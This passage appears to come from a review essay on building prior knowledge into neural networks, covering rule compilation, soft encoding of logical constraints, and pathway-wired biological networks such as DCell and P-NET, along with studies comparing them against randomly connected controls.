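Many of the tasks that made neural networks successful also had inputs that were hard to write rules about. "T at position −12" means the same thing in every promoter sequence, but the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing without its neighbors, and moving the camera slightly changes which pixels show a wheel. People can describe a car in terms of wheels and windows, but a network has to learn to detect these before a rule can refer to them. Geng and colleagues point out a related problem with text, where the vocabulary is so large that rules are hard to express in terms of the raw input.

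Learned features can also replace knowledge that an expert has written down. *Incorporating biological structure into machine learning models in biomedicine* (Crawford and Greene, 2020) describes DeepGO, a network that predicted a protein's function from its sequence and whose connections followed the Gene Ontology, a standard hierarchy of biological functions. DeepGO's developers later got better results with a network that ignored the hierarchy and used only the sequence and its similarity to proteins with known functions. This is a single case, and the similarity measure also brings in some biological knowledge, since it assumes that similar proteins have similar functions.

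Like KBANN's rules, pretraining on a large body of other data gives a network a better starting point than random weights, but it doesn't require an expert to write rules. This probably explains much of the change in language and vision, though the DeepGO comparison doesn't test it directly.

### Costly extraction and softer ways to use rules

Extraction became harder as networks grew. Geng and colleagues write that existing methods are mostly limited to small, fully connected networks and rely on computationally intensive layer-by-layer substitution. This can explain why few people completed the whole cycle of compiling rules and extracting them again. It doesn't explain why people stopped compiling rules, since compiling does not depend on extraction. The problem also applies less to methods such as TREPAN that only query the network.

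A more direct reason is that training may erase the compiled rules. Soft encoding, as d'Avila Garcez and Odense call it, addresses this by making the rules part of the training objective. Training then penalizes the network for breaking a rule, much as it does for misclassifying an example.

Suppose a network takes photographs of roads and estimates the probabilities of "icy" and "wet", and the rule is that every icy road is wet. If the network gives "icy" 0.9 and "wet" 0.2, and we treat the two as independent, the probability that the rule is broken is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One possible training penalty is −ln(1 − 0.72), or 1.27. Raising "wet" to 0.9 cuts the penalty to 0.09. The rule mentions only the network's outputs, so the pixels don't have to correspond to named concepts, and the network can have any architecture. When the rule and the examples conflict, training can produce a compromise.

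Soft encoding gives no guarantee either. If the examples are labeled only for ice, the network can satisfy the rule by classifying every road as wet. D'Avila Garcez and Odense call such solutions reasoning shortcuts.

### The case against calling it a failure

d'Avila Garcez and Odense argue that the supposed choice between logic and neural networks may be a misunderstanding, because successful networks already contain logic. A classifier that must pick one category follows the rule that the categories exclude each other. A convolutional network, the standard design for images, builds in the assumption that an object remains the same object when it moves across the picture. They also cite proofs that whole classes of networks, including transformers, correspond to particular logics. On their view, ordinary training is itself a kind of soft encoding, since a dataset can be described in logic.

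They add that the weaknesses of purely data-driven learning are "becoming hard to ignore", and mention reliability, fairness and the amounts of data and energy it needs.

The convolutional network is their best example because its built-in prior knowledge did scale. But that knowledge is one general assumption about all images, which a designer can state once, so its success does not show that a detailed theory of a particular task would help. The proofs about transformers are even weaker evidence for this, since they apply whether or not anyone has given the network useful rules.

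### Networks wired after biological pathways

Methods close to KBANN have spread most widely in biology. DCell, which Ideker calls a "visible" neural network in *Developing the D-Cell*, has a group of neurons for each of 2,526 subsystems of a cell. Each group sends output only to the groups for the larger subsystems that contain it. Given a list of deleted genes, DCell predicts how well yeast will grow. The Ideker Lab trained it on about 12 million measurements. Crawford and Greene report that it performs about as well as an unconstrained network, so with this much data the benefit of the biological structure is that people can inspect the network.

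P-NET does the same for prostate cancer. Its inputs are mutations and changes in the number of copies of each gene. The next layer has a unit for each gene, and later layers represent 3,007 pathways, from narrow processes to broad ones. The links come from the Reactome pathway database. Elmarakeby and colleagues used 1,013 tumors, 333 of them advanced and resistant to treatment. P-NET's AUC was 0.93, meaning it gave a randomly chosen advanced tumor a higher score than a randomly chosen early one 93% of the time. On tumors from two other studies, it correctly classified 73% of the early ones and 80% of the metastatic ones.

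P-NET's named units also gave biologists a hypothesis to test. The network ranked the gene MDM4 as important, and when the researchers disabled it in prostate cancer cells, the cells multiplied more slowly. Ranking units by influence provides less information than extracting a rule would.

Like KBANN, these networks take their units and links from existing knowledge, in this case a database, but their weights start at random, so no unit begins as an AND or an OR. When Towell and Shavlik kept the promoter network's structure but started its weights at random, it did slightly worse than an ordinary network. P-NET also leaves out every link between genes and pathways that is missing from the database, whereas KBANN adds links with near-zero weights that training can strengthen.

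### Does the biology help, or only the missing links?

A pathway network has far fewer links than a fully connected one, and having fewer links can reduce overfitting. Beating a fully connected network therefore does not show that the biological knowledge is useful. A better control is a network with the same number of links placed at random.

Pedersen, Tesileanu and colleagues ran this test on P-NET in *Reusability report* (2023). They trained 30 networks with the Reactome links and 30 with shuffled links, and the shuffled networks did significantly worse. An earlier system, described in *A biological network-based regularized artificial neural network model for robust phenotype prediction*, also did worse when its developers shuffled its links.

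*Sparsity is All You Need* (Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 pathway networks and came to the opposite conclusion. Each network was trained on 20 random divisions of its data, with real and with random connections. There was no significant difference for 12 of the networks, and the random version was better for the other three (DeepKEGG, PathDNN and MPVNN), which are included in the table.

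| Network | Task | Measure | Real pathways | Random connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | advanced prostate cancer | AUC | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| DeepKEGG | return of cancer | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| PathDNN | response to drugs | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| MPVNN | cancer survival | concordance | 0.632 | 0.645 |

P-NET has a range because the researchers randomized the links from genes to pathways, the links between pathways, or both. The advantages of the random versions are tiny, so the result suggests that the pathways provide no benefit rather than that they do harm.

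The two studies disagree about P-NET, and their designs may explain why. Pedersen and colleagues used one division of the data and varied only the starting weights. Scores vary little under this design, so even a small difference is significant, but that difference may not hold for other patients. Caranzano and colleagues changed the patients each time, which better tests whether a result generalizes. It also makes the scores vary by about 0.02, enough to hide a real benefit of 0.01. Their random networks also kept the number of links per neuron. If this included the gene units, a much-studied gene such as TP53 would have kept its many links, which are some indication that the gene matters.

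In *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework*, P-NET's own developers (Glettig, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that P-NET had the highest median AUC, 0.91, but that randomly connected networks and traditional methods performed similarly. Together, the controls suggest that pathway knowledge adds little accuracy, and that much of the gain over fully connected networks comes from having fewer links.

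Caranzano and colleagues suggest several reasons. Pathway databases cover only some genes, so a network may leave out an important one. The databases also describe pathways as fixed, although pathways change with disease and with the state of the cell.

### Where inserted knowledge still helps

The evidence that built-in knowledge helps when data is scarce is fairly consistent. When trained on 155 tumors, P-NET was significantly better than the fully connected network, and KBANN's advantage was also greatest with few examples. But the P-NET comparison did not include a network with random connections, so P-NET's advantage may come partly or wholly from having fewer connections rather than from the knowledge.

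Most pathway networks work on tables of gene measurements, where every column has a name. Glettig and colleagues trained P-NET on such data from patients' tumors and then predicted mutations in laboratory cell lines. Its AUC for mutations in the gene BRAF was 0.96, compared with 0.86 for a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. For TP53, the AUCs were 0.91 and 0.87. Adding a layer of known links between genes and the proteins that regulate them raised P-NET's AUC for BRAF to 0.97 and left it unchanged for TP53. Here too, a randomly connected network would have been a more informative comparison than a random forest.

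The other common reason to use these networks is that someone needs to audit them. When P-NET predicted TP53 mutations, the three most important genes were MDM2, CDKN1A and BAX, all closely tied to TP53. Most of the top pathways also made sense, although one concerned the movement of receptors in nerve cells. Glettig and colleagues found that the importance of pathway units varied less between training runs in P-NET than in a randomly connected network. That comparison is fair only if the random links stayed the same from run to run, since otherwise a unit would have had different inputs each time.

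The random networks seem to be just as informative about individual genes. Of the 100 most important features in DeepKEGG, 21 had known links to tumors, compared with 20 in its random version.

Naming a unit also does not guarantee that its score is meaningful. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, trained identical networks on identical data and got different explanations depending on the random starting weights. Some units scored highly merely because of their position in the network. An auditor would therefore need to train the network several times and repeat the analysis with shuffled labels. Pedersen and colleagues also found that P-NET and a graph network with similar overall accuracy gave clearly different probabilities for 50 of 102 patients.

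Researchers are still working out when such networks are worth using. Miller, Roman and colleagues write in *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance* (2025) that the kinds of data these networks need "remain poorly understood".

Compiling has a much clearer advantage when the complete rule is known, as in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' card-number check, where training failed. But an ordinary program can also check card numbers, so compiling the rule is useful mainly when the check has to run inside a neural network.
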